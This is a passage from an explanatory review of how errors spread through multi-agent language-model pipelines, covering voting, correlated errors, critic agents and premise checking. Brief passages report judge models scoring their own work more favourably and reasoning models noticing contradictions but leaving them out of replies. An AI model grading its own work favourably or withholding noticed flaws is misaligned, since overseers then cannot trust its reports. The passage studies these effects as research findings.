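| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.4% | 0.8% | 15.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.4% | 3.9% | 22.0% |
| GPT-4o | 40.5% | 11.0% | 28.6% |

Barrak concludes that most unrepaired failures originate with the planner, but this result is partly due to the rule for attributing failures. A failure counts as a critic error if the critic replaced the executor's correct answer with a wrong one. It counts as an executor error if the executor replaced the planner's correct answer with a wrong one and the critic did not correct it. Every other failure counts as a planner error, so a question that is too hard for all three models is attributed to the planner because the planner answers first.

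Later stages often corrected wrong first answers. On AGIEval, GPT-4o gave 213 wrong first answers in 526 attempts, but the reported accuracies imply that only 84 final answers were wrong. With Gemini as planner, there were 58 wrong first answers and 57 wrong final ones. GPT-4o's first answers were wrong more than five times as often as Gemini's, yet a pipeline that ran from GPT-4o through Claude to Gemini was right on 90.9% of the questions, close to the 92.4% for the reverse order.

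Gemini alone also scored 92.4%, so much of the apparent repair may have been Gemini answering the question afresh, which it could do because every stage received the original question. The later stages in Singh and Pawar's pipeline could not do this because they did not have the filings. Repair was also weaker on the logic questions, where GPT-4o's 162 wrong first answers led to 136 wrong final answers.

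In code repair, errors can start at the planning stage. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) ran seven agent systems, all using GPT-4o-mini, on security tasks and confirmed 170 cases in which the code passed the available functional checks but was still insecure. Multi-agent systems produced 115 of these, and in 87 of the 115 (76%) the flaw first appeared in a planning or design stage.

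In one case, the task was to write code that returns a file the user asks for. The planner divided the work into reading the file and formatting the response, but left out the need to restrict users to a permitted folder. The engineer followed the plan and joined the user's text to a folder path without checking where the result pointed, so a user could reach files elsewhere on the machine. The reviewer checked the code against the same incomplete plan, found that it did everything listed, and approved it.

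In the cases they confirmed, Bai and colleagues found that reviewers rarely flagged the flaw. But the sample includes only insecure code that got through, so it leaves out any flaws that reviewers caught and had fixed. The planning stage also may not be the underlying cause. Single-agent systems, which have no separate planner, produced the other 55 cases. On 26 tasks, at least three of the seven systems left the same type of weakness, and these tasks account for 107 of the 170 cases. All the systems used the same model, so a planner may just be the first to make a mistake that the model would have made anyway.

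### Later agents that reduce errors

Errors can decrease as agents pass text along. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of two or three agents on general-knowledge topics such as DNA and the Roman Empire. Each agent received the original prompt and any earlier answers, then wrote an updated answer. In the three-agent chains, a score for unsupported claims (from 0 to 1) fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last.

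They also matched individual claims between consecutive answers. In 54.6% of these transitions the later agent corrected or weakened an unsupported claim, and in only 7.3% it made one worse. In another 15.2% it deleted a claim or spoiled a sound one, which may help explain why factual accuracy fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, while the score for unsupported claims improved.

The experiment does not establish that a later position in the chain caused the improvement, because the models seem to have worked in a fixed order, with GPT-5.3 first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama 3 70B third. The average for the third agent matches Llama's to six decimal places, and the averages for the first agents match GPT-5.3's in the same way. Llama might have received the lowest score in any position. Running the same models in different orders would separate the effect of position from the effect of the model.

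### Error amplification by system structure

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports two numbers, 17.2 and 4.4, that seem to measure how much multi-agent systems multiply errors. The paper compares single agents with four kinds of multi-agent system on six benchmarks, using models from GPT-5 nano to Claude Sonnet 4.5. In an independent system, several agents work in parallel and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them. In a centralised system, an orchestrator assigns work and checks the results. In a decentralised system, agents debate with each other. A hybrid system combines an orchestrator with some direct exchange between agents.

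| System | Amplification factor | Mean success rate | Error rate relative to a single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Centralised | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |
| Decentralised | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Independent | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |

The amplification factor estimates the extra computation caused by coordination failures between agents, based on the tokens in their records. It does not count wrong answers. A single agent failed on 53% of the tasks, so no system could have failed 17 times as often. The last column, calculated from the mean success rates, shows that independent systems failed about 18% more often than single agents, while the other three failed about as often as single agents. Kim and colleagues put this task-level ratio at about 1.1 to 1.3.

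The 17.2 figure is also hard to interpret. Independent agents do not communicate, and the same study records no coordination failures for them, so it is unclear what the extra work consists of. The figure also does not describe a pipeline like the furniture one, where each stage depends on the one before, because independent agents do not build on each other's output.

Kim and colleagues attribute the lower factor for centralised systems to the orchestrator, which can catch errors before it combines the results. Their rates for particular types of error are easier to interpret than the factor. Independent systems failed to use information established earlier at a rate of 24.1%, compared with 8.3% for centralised systems. The rates for logical contradictions were 16.8% and 9.1%, respectively.

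Fewer errors of these kinds did not guarantee better results. On financial analysis, centralised systems succeeded 63% of the time, compared with 35% for single agents. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the last, they succeeded 28% of the time, compared with 57% for single agents. The study assigns centralised systems the same amplification factor, 4.4, on both benchmarks. In a statistical model that included other measures of coordination, this factor on its own did not significantly predict performance.

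## Majority voting and shared mistakes

The least successful systems in Kim and colleagues' comparison ran several agents in parallel and joined their outputs without comparing them. Majority voting takes the least compute of any way to compare outputs, but extra voters help only if they make different mistakes.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French mathematician Condorcet set out the classic case for voting in 1785. Suppose that an odd number of voters, *n*, choose between two answers, and that each voter is right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The majority is right whenever more than half of the voters are, which happens with probability

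P(majority right) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every *k* above *n*/2

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* voters are right. If five voters are each right 70% of the time, the chance that exactly three are right is 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3², or 30.9%. The chance of exactly four is 36.0%, and of all five 16.8%, so the majority is right 83.7% of the time.

As the number of voters grows, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% if *p* is above one half and 0% if *p* is below it. Five voters that are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority only 32% of the time.

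With more than two possible answers, the right one can win without a majority, but it still needs more votes than any other answer. In *Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence* (2025), groups of 20 voters diagnosed 1,500 clinical cases, choosing from over 100 possible diseases. Voting improved on the best single model by only 1.8 percentage points.

### A false premise shared by every voter

Suppose that on 10% of tasks every voter starts from the same false premise and gets the answer wrong. To be right on 70% of all tasks, each voter must be right on 77.8% of the remaining ones (0.7 ÷ 0.9). If errors on those remaining tasks are independent, a majority of five is right on 92.4% of them, or 83.1% of all tasks.

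| Voters | All errors independent | False premise shared on 10% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 83.1% |
| 9 | 90.1% | 87.3% |
| 25 | 98.3% | 89.9% |
| No limit | 100% | 90.0% |

With five voters, the shared premise lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point, so a developer who tests a five-way vote could see almost exactly the gain that Condorcet's formula predicts and wrongly conclude that the errors are independent. The loss becomes noticeable only with more voters, because accuracy cannot exceed 90% however many are added.

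The remaining errors also become harder to notice. The false premise accounts for 59% of the majority's errors with five voters and 99% with 25, so nearly every mistake left after a large vote is one that all the voters share. The same thing happened when Yu and colleagues put an error into the input that every agent read.

Software engineers met this problem long before language models. Some safety-critical systems run several versions of a program, written by separate teams, and use the output that most versions give. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written versions fail independently. Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions from the same specification, and each version went through a million tests. The individual programs were very reliable, but several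 failed on the same test much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

### Repeated runs of one model

On a single question, separate runs of one model are independent because each run uses fresh randomness. Across a set of questions, their errors are correlated because some questions are much harder for the model than others. Suppose a model is right in 90% of runs on three-quarters of the questions and in 10% of runs on the rest. Its average accuracy is 70%, as in Condorcet's example, but a vote over five runs reaches only 74.6%, and unlimited runs would reach 75%. Adding runs makes the vote more likely to be right on questions where the right answer is already the model's most common one, and more likely to be wrong on the others.

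*From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026) found this pattern in votes over plans for multi-step workflows. When the vote was repeated with new samples from Qwen3.5-9B, the same wrong plan won again in 24 of 25 cases. Generating the plans with a different procedure still led to the same wrong winner in 14 of 15 cases. Changing the procedure helped more with GPT-4o-mini, where the same wrong plan won again in only 5 of 22 cases. Many of the winning plans had a valid structure but contained a subtle error, such as the wrong tool or a mistaken dependency between steps.

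Wrong votes are sometimes less stable. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) took a vote over 16 answers from each of three open reasoning models on 150 competition mathematics questions. They then drew eight more answers from the same model and changed the result only if enough of them agreed on a different answer. The result never changed with a threshold of seven out of eight, and rarely changed with a threshold of five. When the first vote was wrong, it usually went uncorrected because the new answers did not agree on any one answer. Low agreement would have been a useful warning on those questions, but the workflow planner repeated its errors, so they would have looked well supported.

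Parallel runs do not share most of their errors. *ExComm* (2026) ran four agents in parallel, all using Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and had other models classify the errors in the agents' intermediate beliefs. Between 67% and 72% of the errors contradicted another agent's belief at the same step. Other agents shared only 6% of the errors on competition mathematics and 14% on general assistant tasks. These low rates are compatible with the recurring wrong plans, because a vote filters out errors that differ between runs and leaves the shared ones. The results also suggest comparing runs before they finish, while the contradictions are still visible.

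### Votes across different models

Using different models reduces the overlap in errors but does not remove it. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) reports a correlation between errors of 0.68 for repeated runs of one model, 0.52 for models from the same family and 0.47 for models from different families. A vote among 32 runs of Qwen3-235B solved 43.3% of the 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, while a vote among four different models, with one answer each, solved 70.0%. Some of that gap could come from the other three models being stronger. When Liu compared groups with the same average accuracy, different models still did better than repeated runs by 12.5 to 16.7 percentage points, or about four or five problems.

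A wrong answer is more likely to win a majority vote when models tend to choose the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this tendency in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they agreed 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if each picked a wrong option at random. On a second set of questions, most with ten options, pairs drawn from 349 models agreed 42% of the time when both were wrong, against an expected 13%. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, regardless of company. Some of this agreement may come from faulty answer keys, which would mark two accurate models wrong for giving the same correct answer.

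Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked how many independent votes a panel of models is worth. The calculation uses φ, the correlation between two models' records of right and wrong answers, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always fail together. The average of *n* independent votes has variance σ²/*n*. If every pair of votes has correlation φ, the variance is 1 + (*n* − 1)φ times as large, so the panel's average is only as steady as that of

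*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)φ)

independent votes. Kohli's panel had nine models from seven companies, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. Their task was to decide whether one statement followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The mean correlation was 0.391, which makes nine models worth 9 ÷ 4.13, or 2.18, independent votes. However many similar models joined the panel, the figure could not exceed 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6.

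The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, while the best single model was right on 71.8%. In a simulation where the models kept their individual error patterns but voted independently, the majority was right about 94% of the time. Unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation between their errors to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Choosing models from different companies helped little, and the pair with the most correlated errors was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

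Each reference answer in this test was the most common choice among 100 people, and a third of the items came from those on which people disagreed most. On such items, a shared "error" may be a reasonable minority reading. But Kohli also ran the panel on 1,000 comparisons of chatbot replies with definite correct answers. There, the panel was worth 1.99 votes and scored 92.7%, while the best single model scored 95.5%.

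The effective number of votes also does not directly determine accuracy. In the example where voters share a premise on 10% of tasks, φ is 0.26, so five voters count as only 2.45 independent votes. Their majority is still right 83.1% of the time, almost as often as the majority of five independent voters. The formula measures how much noise averaging removes, but the accuracy of a vote also depends on whether the shared failures are spread across many questions or concentrated on a few.

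A group can also share many errors and still improve on its typical member. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 305 four-option questions to 15 models. On average, 87% of the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. They conclude that voting does not help, which is true for a developer who already knows which model is best, but the vote beat 11 of the 15 models and the average score of about 75%.

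### The all-wrong rate

A vote, or a router that sends each question to one model, can return a correct answer only if at least one model gives it. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, notes that the accuracy of any such method cannot exceed 1 − β, where β is the share of questions that every model gets wrong. In the shared-premise example, β approaches 10% as voters are added, which produces the 90% limit. The 1 − β limit does not apply to methods that generate a new answer from the models' answers.

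Pairwise correlations cannot reveal β. A small example shows why, with models A, B and C answering four yes-or-no questions in each of two tests:

| Question | Models wrong in the first test | Models wrong in the second test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | A |
| 2 | A and B | B |
| 3 | A and C | C |
| 4 | B and C | A, B and C |

In both tests, each model misses two questions and each pair misses exactly one question together, so every pairwise correlation is zero. Yet the all-wrong rate is 0% in the first test and 25% in the second. A perfect selector could therefore score 100% in the first and 75% in the second, while a majority vote scores 25% and 75%. A low all-wrong rate means that at least one model usually gives the right answer, but a majority vote may still miss it.

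Chen measured the rate in 2026 across up to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Task | Models | Questions | Missed by every model | Best single model | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 67 | 330 | 17 (5.2%) | 83.6% | 94.8% |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 63 | 5 (7.9%) | 82.5% | 92.1% |
| Graduate science, multiple choice (GPQA Diamond) | 52 | 130 | 0 | 84.6% | 100% |

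On the mathematics questions, a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted an all-wrong rate of 2.1%, less than half the observed 5.2%. The gap grew as Chen added models to the group. The counts are small, though, and the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 3.0% to 8.1%.

Some of the 17 mathematics failures may also not be shared mistakes. In Liu's test, a single Qwen model had twelve attempts at each of the same benchmark's 500 problems and never solved just seven of them (1.4%). It therefore solved at least ten of the 17 that all of Chen's models supposedly missed. The discrepancy is likely due to differences in how the two studies set up the models or matched their answers. For example, a grader that rejects a correct answer for its format can make a question look unsolvable.

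The 100% ceiling on the science questions is misleadingly high, because with four options and 52 models, some model will often pick the right option by luck. Chen removed the options from 79 of the questions and had a panel of models grade the written answers. No model gave a correct written answer to 10 of the 79 questions (12.7%), whereas at least one model had answered each of the 79 correctly in multiple-choice form. Multiple-choice results are therefore a poor guide to the ceiling for open tasks such as writing a financial note.

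Even below the ceiling, the right answer may be hard to pick out. On an easier mix of questions, the best of 15 models scored 92.3% and the ceiling was 96.7%, but four methods for routing questions closed almost none of that 4.4-point gap. Chen also took a vote in every group of three from the 15 models. On average, the vote scored 10 points below the group's best member on hard questions and 2 points below on the easier mix, because two weaker models can outvote a stronger one. When the models were about equally accurate, three different models beat three runs of the best model by an average of 2.7 points.

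Ma and Zhang reached a similar conclusion about models of unequal strength. Letting a stronger model override a weaker model's vote often gave better results than the weaker model alone, but never clearly beat the stronger model alone, even when the stronger model's vote used only eight answers.

### Voting on every small step

Voting can work extremely well under the right conditions. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used it to complete a Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes just over a million moves. Their system, MAKER, makes a separate model call for each move, with only the information needed for that move. It keeps sampling until one candidate move has *k* more votes than any other, then goes on to the next step. It also discards responses with warning signs such as bad formatting, since a model that gets the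 format wrong may have made reasoning errors too.

If the right move has probability *p* and competes with a single wrong one, the right move wins with probability

P(step right) = *p*ᵏ / (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ)

At 99% accuracy per call, a run of a million moves without voting has almost no chance of being flawless. Requiring the winning answer at each move to lead by three votes raises that chance to about 34%, and requiring a lead of four raises it to about 99%. Each extra vote in the required lead makes an error at a given move about 99 times less likely. Voting on whole solutions with the same lead of four would be useless, because hardly any of them would be correct.

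Voting at each step works only if the right answer is always more likely than any wrong one. At a step where most calls agree on a wrong move, extra votes make that move more likely to win, and one such step is enough to spoil the run. The puzzle suits the method because each move is simple, answers can be compared exactly, and the researchers defined the steps in advance. Voting can also stop an error before later stages reuse it. For example, if four of five extraction runs correctly copy 63 and one copies 83, the vote keeps 63. Voting does not protect against a mistaken plan that every call carries out correctly.

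### Agreement between models and trained checkers

Liu's main experiment used agreement between models to choose among finished solutions. Qwen3-235B wrote twelve solutions to each problem, and several methods each picked one. In the cross-model method, four models from different families, including Qwen3-235B, each solved the problem once without seeing the candidates, and the system picked a candidate that matched their most common answer. The alternatives included two step-checkers, which are models trained on labelled solutions to score each reasoning step, and two other trained checkers that judged solutions in different ways.

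| Selection method | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 (30 problems) | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote among the 12 candidates | 95.2% | 36.7% | 33.3% |
| Qwen step-checker, 7B | 92.8% | 33.3% | 29.3% |
| Qwen step-checker, 72B | 94.6% | 50.0% | 32.3% |
| AceMath outcome checker, 72B | 95.6% | 56.7% | 30.3% |
| ThinkPRM reasoning checker, 14B | 93.6% | 33.3% | 26.8% |
| Cross-model agreement | 96.6% | 56.7% | 35.9% |
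| Best possible choice | 98.6% | 56.7% | 53.0% |

Cross-model agreement beat both step-checkers on MATH-500 by more than chance would explain. Its leads over the AceMath checker on MATH-500 and over the larger step-checker on GPQA were within the margin of error. The GPQA scores are also oddly low. Random guessing would score 25%, and the best model in Chen's test scored 84.6% on questions from the same set. The evidence that the method wins in mathematics is therefore stronger than the evidence that it wins elsewhere.

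The two methods also do unequal amounts of work. A step-checker reads an existing solution, while Liu's panel solves the problem four more times, and a panel with stronger models adds knowledge that the original model lacked. Liu acknowledges that the panel's vote does not beat its strongest member when the members differ greatly in ability. Querying two models first, and the other two only if their answers differ, reduces the number of calls. On MATH-500, this took an average of 2.2 calls per problem and matched the full panel's accuracy.

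On mathematics, different models' wrong answers usually differed, which is the condition this method depends on. When all four models agreed on a MATH-500 answer, they were right 99.5% of the time. Unanimous answers were right only 76.9% of the time on GPQA and 70.2% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test with up to ten options per question. Some of the shared GPQA errors came from conventions that all the models followed, such as reporting a quantity in the unit that textbooks normally use when the question required another. Agreement among models trained on similar textbooks does not reveal this kind of premise-level error.

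### Reading the candidates instead of counting them

A rule that only counts answers cannot favour a minority with the better argument. Suppose three of five agents answer 9.9% and two answer 7.5%. If the rule picks 9.9% when that is correct, it must also pick 9.9% when that is wrong, because the count is the same in both cases. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) proves a general version of this for all rules that use only the final answers and treat every agent and every answer alike. A system has to examine the agents' reasoning to do better.

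*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgentAuditor, a system that compares solutions where they diverge. It splits each solution into steps and merges steps that mean the same thing, producing a tree that branches where the solutions disagree. At each branching point, a judge model receives the reasoning up to that point and the next few steps of each branch, then picks the branch with better support. The researchers also trained the judge on examples designed to stop it from simply following the larger group.

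They tested it with small models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the results depended on which side had the right answer:

| Method | Right when the majority was right | Right when only a minority was right |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100% | 0% |
| Judge reading the full solutions | 89.6% | 6.7% |
| Model solving the problem again | 76.9% | 34.7% |
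| AgentAuditor | 97.3% | 65.4% |

AgentAuditor got 2.7% of the questions wrong that the majority had answered correctly, and got 65.4% right of those that only a minority had answered correctly. At these rates, it is more accurate than voting if there is at least one question of the second kind for every 24 of the first. The judge that read full solutions got a larger share of the first kind wrong than it got right of the second, so it would usually lower accuracy. AgentAuditor improved on voting by an average of about 3 points across four benchmarks, but on GSM8K the gain was less than one point with the strongest model tested, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen.

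*RTLC* (Morandi, 2026) also found only a small gain, with a stronger model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged which of two replies was correct for 350 difficult questions, producing ten verdicts with reasons per question. A vote over the ten was right 77.7% of the time. A further call that read all ten and wrote a final verdict was right 78.6% of the time, a difference of three questions. The paper also reports that the final verdict was right in 18 of the 24 cases where it differed from the vote, but that would imply a gain of 12 questions, so the two results are inconsistent.

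Reading the candidate answers can correct a wrong vote only if one of them is right. In Ma and Zhang's mathematics test, the vote over 16 answers was right 78.4% of the time, and at least one answer was right 87.7% of the time. So in 57% of the cases where the vote was wrong, none of the 16 answers was right, and even a perfect reader could have corrected only the other 43%.

When a majority vote is wrong, the right answer is sometimes missing from all the candidates, and how often this happens varies widely. In Liu's pools of twelve candidates from one model, it was missing in about 29% of wrong votes on MATH-500 and about 70% on GPQA. With Manrique and colleagues' 15 models, which answered questions with four options each, it was missing in only about 10%, though some of the right answers may have been guesses. Using different models gives a wider range of answers to choose from, and reading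 the models' reasons is most promising when they disagree.

A method that produces new answers can correct mistakes that choosing among existing answers cannot. Ma and Zhang had the models write programs to solve the same mathematics questions, ran the programs, and replaced the majority answer if at least six of eight programs agreed on a different one. This corrected 2.6 wrong votes per 100 questions without changing any correct ones to wrong answers. In the furniture pipeline, if all five extraction runs copy the figures for fiscal 2024, a reader sees five matching candidates and has no alternative to choose. It would have to extract the 2025 figures itself to correct the note.

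## What critic agents catch and miss

A critic can reject every candidate answer, whereas majority voting can only select one of them. But the critic must first detect that the answers are wrong, which depends largely on what material it receives and on whether it is the same model that wrote them.

### Types of critic

Each row of this table adds to the material in the row above.

| The critic sees | What it can find in the furniture note | What it is likely to miss |
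|---|---|---|
| Only the finished note | A margin that does not follow from the figures in the note | The miscopied 83 |
| The earlier stages' working | A figure that changed between one stage and the next | The miscopied 83, which is already in the first stage's output |
| The annual report | The miscopied 83 and the unsupported remark about cost control | The wrong fiscal year |
| The analyst's request | The wrong fiscal year | A request in which the analyst typed the wrong year |

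A critic can find only the errors that its material allows it to detect, and the choice of model affects how likely it is to find them. A second reading by the same model will probably catch a slip such as a miscopied digit, because the model is unlikely to make that slip twice. But a model that took "last fiscal year" to mean 2024 while extracting the figures may well take it the same way while reviewing them. Using a different model as the critic should therefore help most with misreadings and gaps in knowledge, and least with random slips.

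### Models that review their own work

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Jie Huang and colleagues had models review and revise their own answers to reasoning questions without outside feedback. Accuracy did not improve and often fell. In 2024, OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to criticise code. It found more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported bugs that did not exist.

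Later results on self-review are mixed. In Barrak's tests, GPT-4o alone answered 44% of AGIEval's exam questions correctly. With GPT-4o in all three roles, a simple pipeline scored 57%, and one that passed answers between stages in a fixed, validated format scored 77%. On LogiQA's logic questions, GPT-4o scored 67% alone and 71% in both pipelines. Much of the gain on the exam questions therefore came with the change of format, not from review alone. GPT-4o alone typically took less than a second per question, so the later stages may have helped partly by giving it more time to work.

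Vijayaraghavan and colleagues asked a model to verify its work in five trials where it had correctly reconciled a set of invoices. In three of the five, it switched to a wrong answer. They conclude that self-checking lowers accuracy, but every trial started from a right answer, so accuracy could only stay the same or fall.

A model may leave an error alone because it lacks the knowledge to correct it, or because it does not use knowledge that it has. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated the two by putting the same error in two places. In one condition the error was in the user's message. In the other it was at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continued. Tsui defines the blind spot as

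blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message)

Self-Correction Bench (Tsui, 2025) measures a model's "blind spot", the relative drop in its accuracy when an error is in its own earlier output instead of the user's message. A model that reaches the right answer 60% of the time when the error is in the user's message and 21% when it is in its own output has a blind spot of 65%. The average for 14 open models without built-in reasoning was 64.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4, from 2025, had a blind spot of 41.4%. Adding "Wait" after the error shrank the open models' blind spot by 89%, so the models could often have corrected the error but didn't. Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. Most collections of example replies contain almost no corrections, while those generated by reasoning models contain many.

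A separate critic call avoids this problem because it receives the text as input, not as the start of its own reply. But most of the benchmark's errors were planted or came from other models. When Tsui presented models with their own errors as if a user had written them, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. They may not have known enough to catch the rest.

Authorship labels also bias critics. In comparisons across pairs of models, *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models rate their own earlier outputs more favourably than identical outputs attributed to other models. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), all ten judges scored work higher when it was labelled as their own than when it was labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 raised its scores for work labelled as its own, whereas GPT-5.5 lowered its scores for work labelled as someone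 else's. Without labels, the judges showed little preference for their own work, so a developer can avoid much of this bias by not telling the critic who wrote the work.

Lu and colleagues compared self-review with review by other models on nine benchmarks. Their measure, verifier gain, is the accuracy of the accepted solutions minus the accuracy of all solutions. For the 200 furniture notes, the gain would be 93.5% minus 80%, or 13.5 points. The gain was smallest when models checked their own solutions and largest when the solver and the critic came from different model families. Models that solved more problems were more accurate critics overall, but they were also more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or their own family.

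One possible reason is that newer models already check their work while solving a problem, so the errors that remain have passed one check by the same model. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the outputs from Qwen3 models, but in only 1% to 2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

A model reviewing its own work can also reject correct solutions. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, Tanveer (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solve 100 olympiad mathematics problems and gave the same solutions to three reviewers. If a reviewer rejected a solution, Gemini could revise it once.

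| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41 of 48 (85%) | 18 of 52 (35%) | 58% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27 of 48 (56%) | 1 of 52 (2%) | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 of 48 (4%) | 0 of 52 | 52% |

Gemini caught the most errors in its own work, but it also rejected a third of its right answers. These false alarms did little damage because, when revising, Gemini kept 15 of the 18 right answers it had rejected and made only the other three wrong.

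Final accuracy was six points higher with gpt-oss-20b as the reviewer than with self-review, but the difference could be due to chance. Its false alarm rate was low partly because 16% of its reviews were unreadable and Tanveer counted unreadable reviews as acceptances. The experiment used only one model of each kind, so it cannot separate the effect of a different model family from the effect of a more capable reviewer. The weakest reviewer could solve almost none of the problems, and its reviews did not change any answers.

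### Fresh sessions and different models

If a critic works in the same conversation as the author, it sees all the reasoning that led to the error. Starting a new session removes that history. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) tested this on 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation text with 150 planted errors. A review in a new session clearly beat a second review in the original session, but was not significantly better than a single review there.

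The follow-up, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), added reviewers from other companies. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the texts under review. In the last four rows, the reviewer saw only the text, not the request it answered.

| Reviewer | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, original session | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| Claude, second review in that session | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |
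| Claude, fresh session | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.9% | 34.2% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.3% | 29.2% | 29.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.8% | 27.5% | 32.1% |

Every reviewer missed at least 60% of the planted errors. Their precision is probably higher than the table shows, because the scoring counted any real defect they found that nobody had planted as a false alarm.

Two reviews caught more errors than one review did, especially when the reviewers were different models. One fresh review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), compared with 64 (42.7%) for two fresh reviews by Claude. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer. The comparison also used the best of Claude's three runs, which found 56 errors, while the other two found 37 and 29.

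The two models' misses still overlapped. Claude found 56 errors in that run and GPT-5.4 found 64. Together they found 85, but they would have found about 96 if their successes had been independent.

The best reviewer also depended on the material. Claude did best on code, with an F1 score of 40.7%, but all six set-ups with another company's model beat all four Claude set-ups on documents. The other models also raised false alarms, about 9% of which seemed to come from gaps in their knowledge. In most of these, the model claimed that a real tool or feature did not exist.

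Showing the reviewer the original request made almost no difference to GPT-5.4's score, and both Gemini models scored slightly higher without it. The planted errors were mostly faults within the text, so these results don't mean that a critic can do without the request.

These results call for more caution than most. The records of the Claude reviews don't include the raw model output, and a program matched Claude's findings to the planted errors partly by shared keywords. The error descriptions were in Korean, but 20 of the 30 Claude reviews in the main comparison were in English, so the program may have undercounted Claude's successes.

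### Whether critics challenge false premises

A critic that has the analyst's request can catch the wrong-year note only if it questions how the earlier stages interpreted the request. Many models from 2024 and 2025 rarely questioned a premise unless instructed to. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, put flaws into 1,200 mathematics problems. In one problem, 10% of a library's books are German in one sentence and 20% in another. Fifteen models received each problem both with and without an instruction to check the premises for errors.

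| Model | Flaws reported without the instruction | Flaws reported with it |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 4.0% | 74.2% |
| GPT-4o | 11.0% | 57.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28.2% | 73.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.2% | 69.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 38.2% | 77.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.5% | 68.8% |

These models could find most of the flaws when they looked for them. Some reasoning models noticed a contradiction while working through a problem but left it out of the reply. The experiment did not test the same instruction on sound problems, so the false alarm rate is unknown. This gap is important because a model told to look for errors may also report errors where there are none.

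Asking a model directly whether a question is sound may not help much either. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* includes a test on 1,000 questions from Reddit, half of them with a false premise. Qwen2.5-7B's average soundness score was 0.93 for the sound questions and 0.84 for those with a false premise. Across five models, confidence in the answer distinguished the two groups at or near chance level.

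Models may find a false premise harder to challenge inside a longer task. In Wizwand's *Error Correction on 300 False Premises*, a table of results from May 2026, GPT-5.1 corrected 96% of the premises in isolation but only 10% in context. Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected 99% in isolation and 68% in context. Wizwand collects other people's results, so these figures deserve less weight than figures taken directly from the studies. If the pattern holds, a critic might catch more false premises by first listing a document's assumptions and then judging each one separately.

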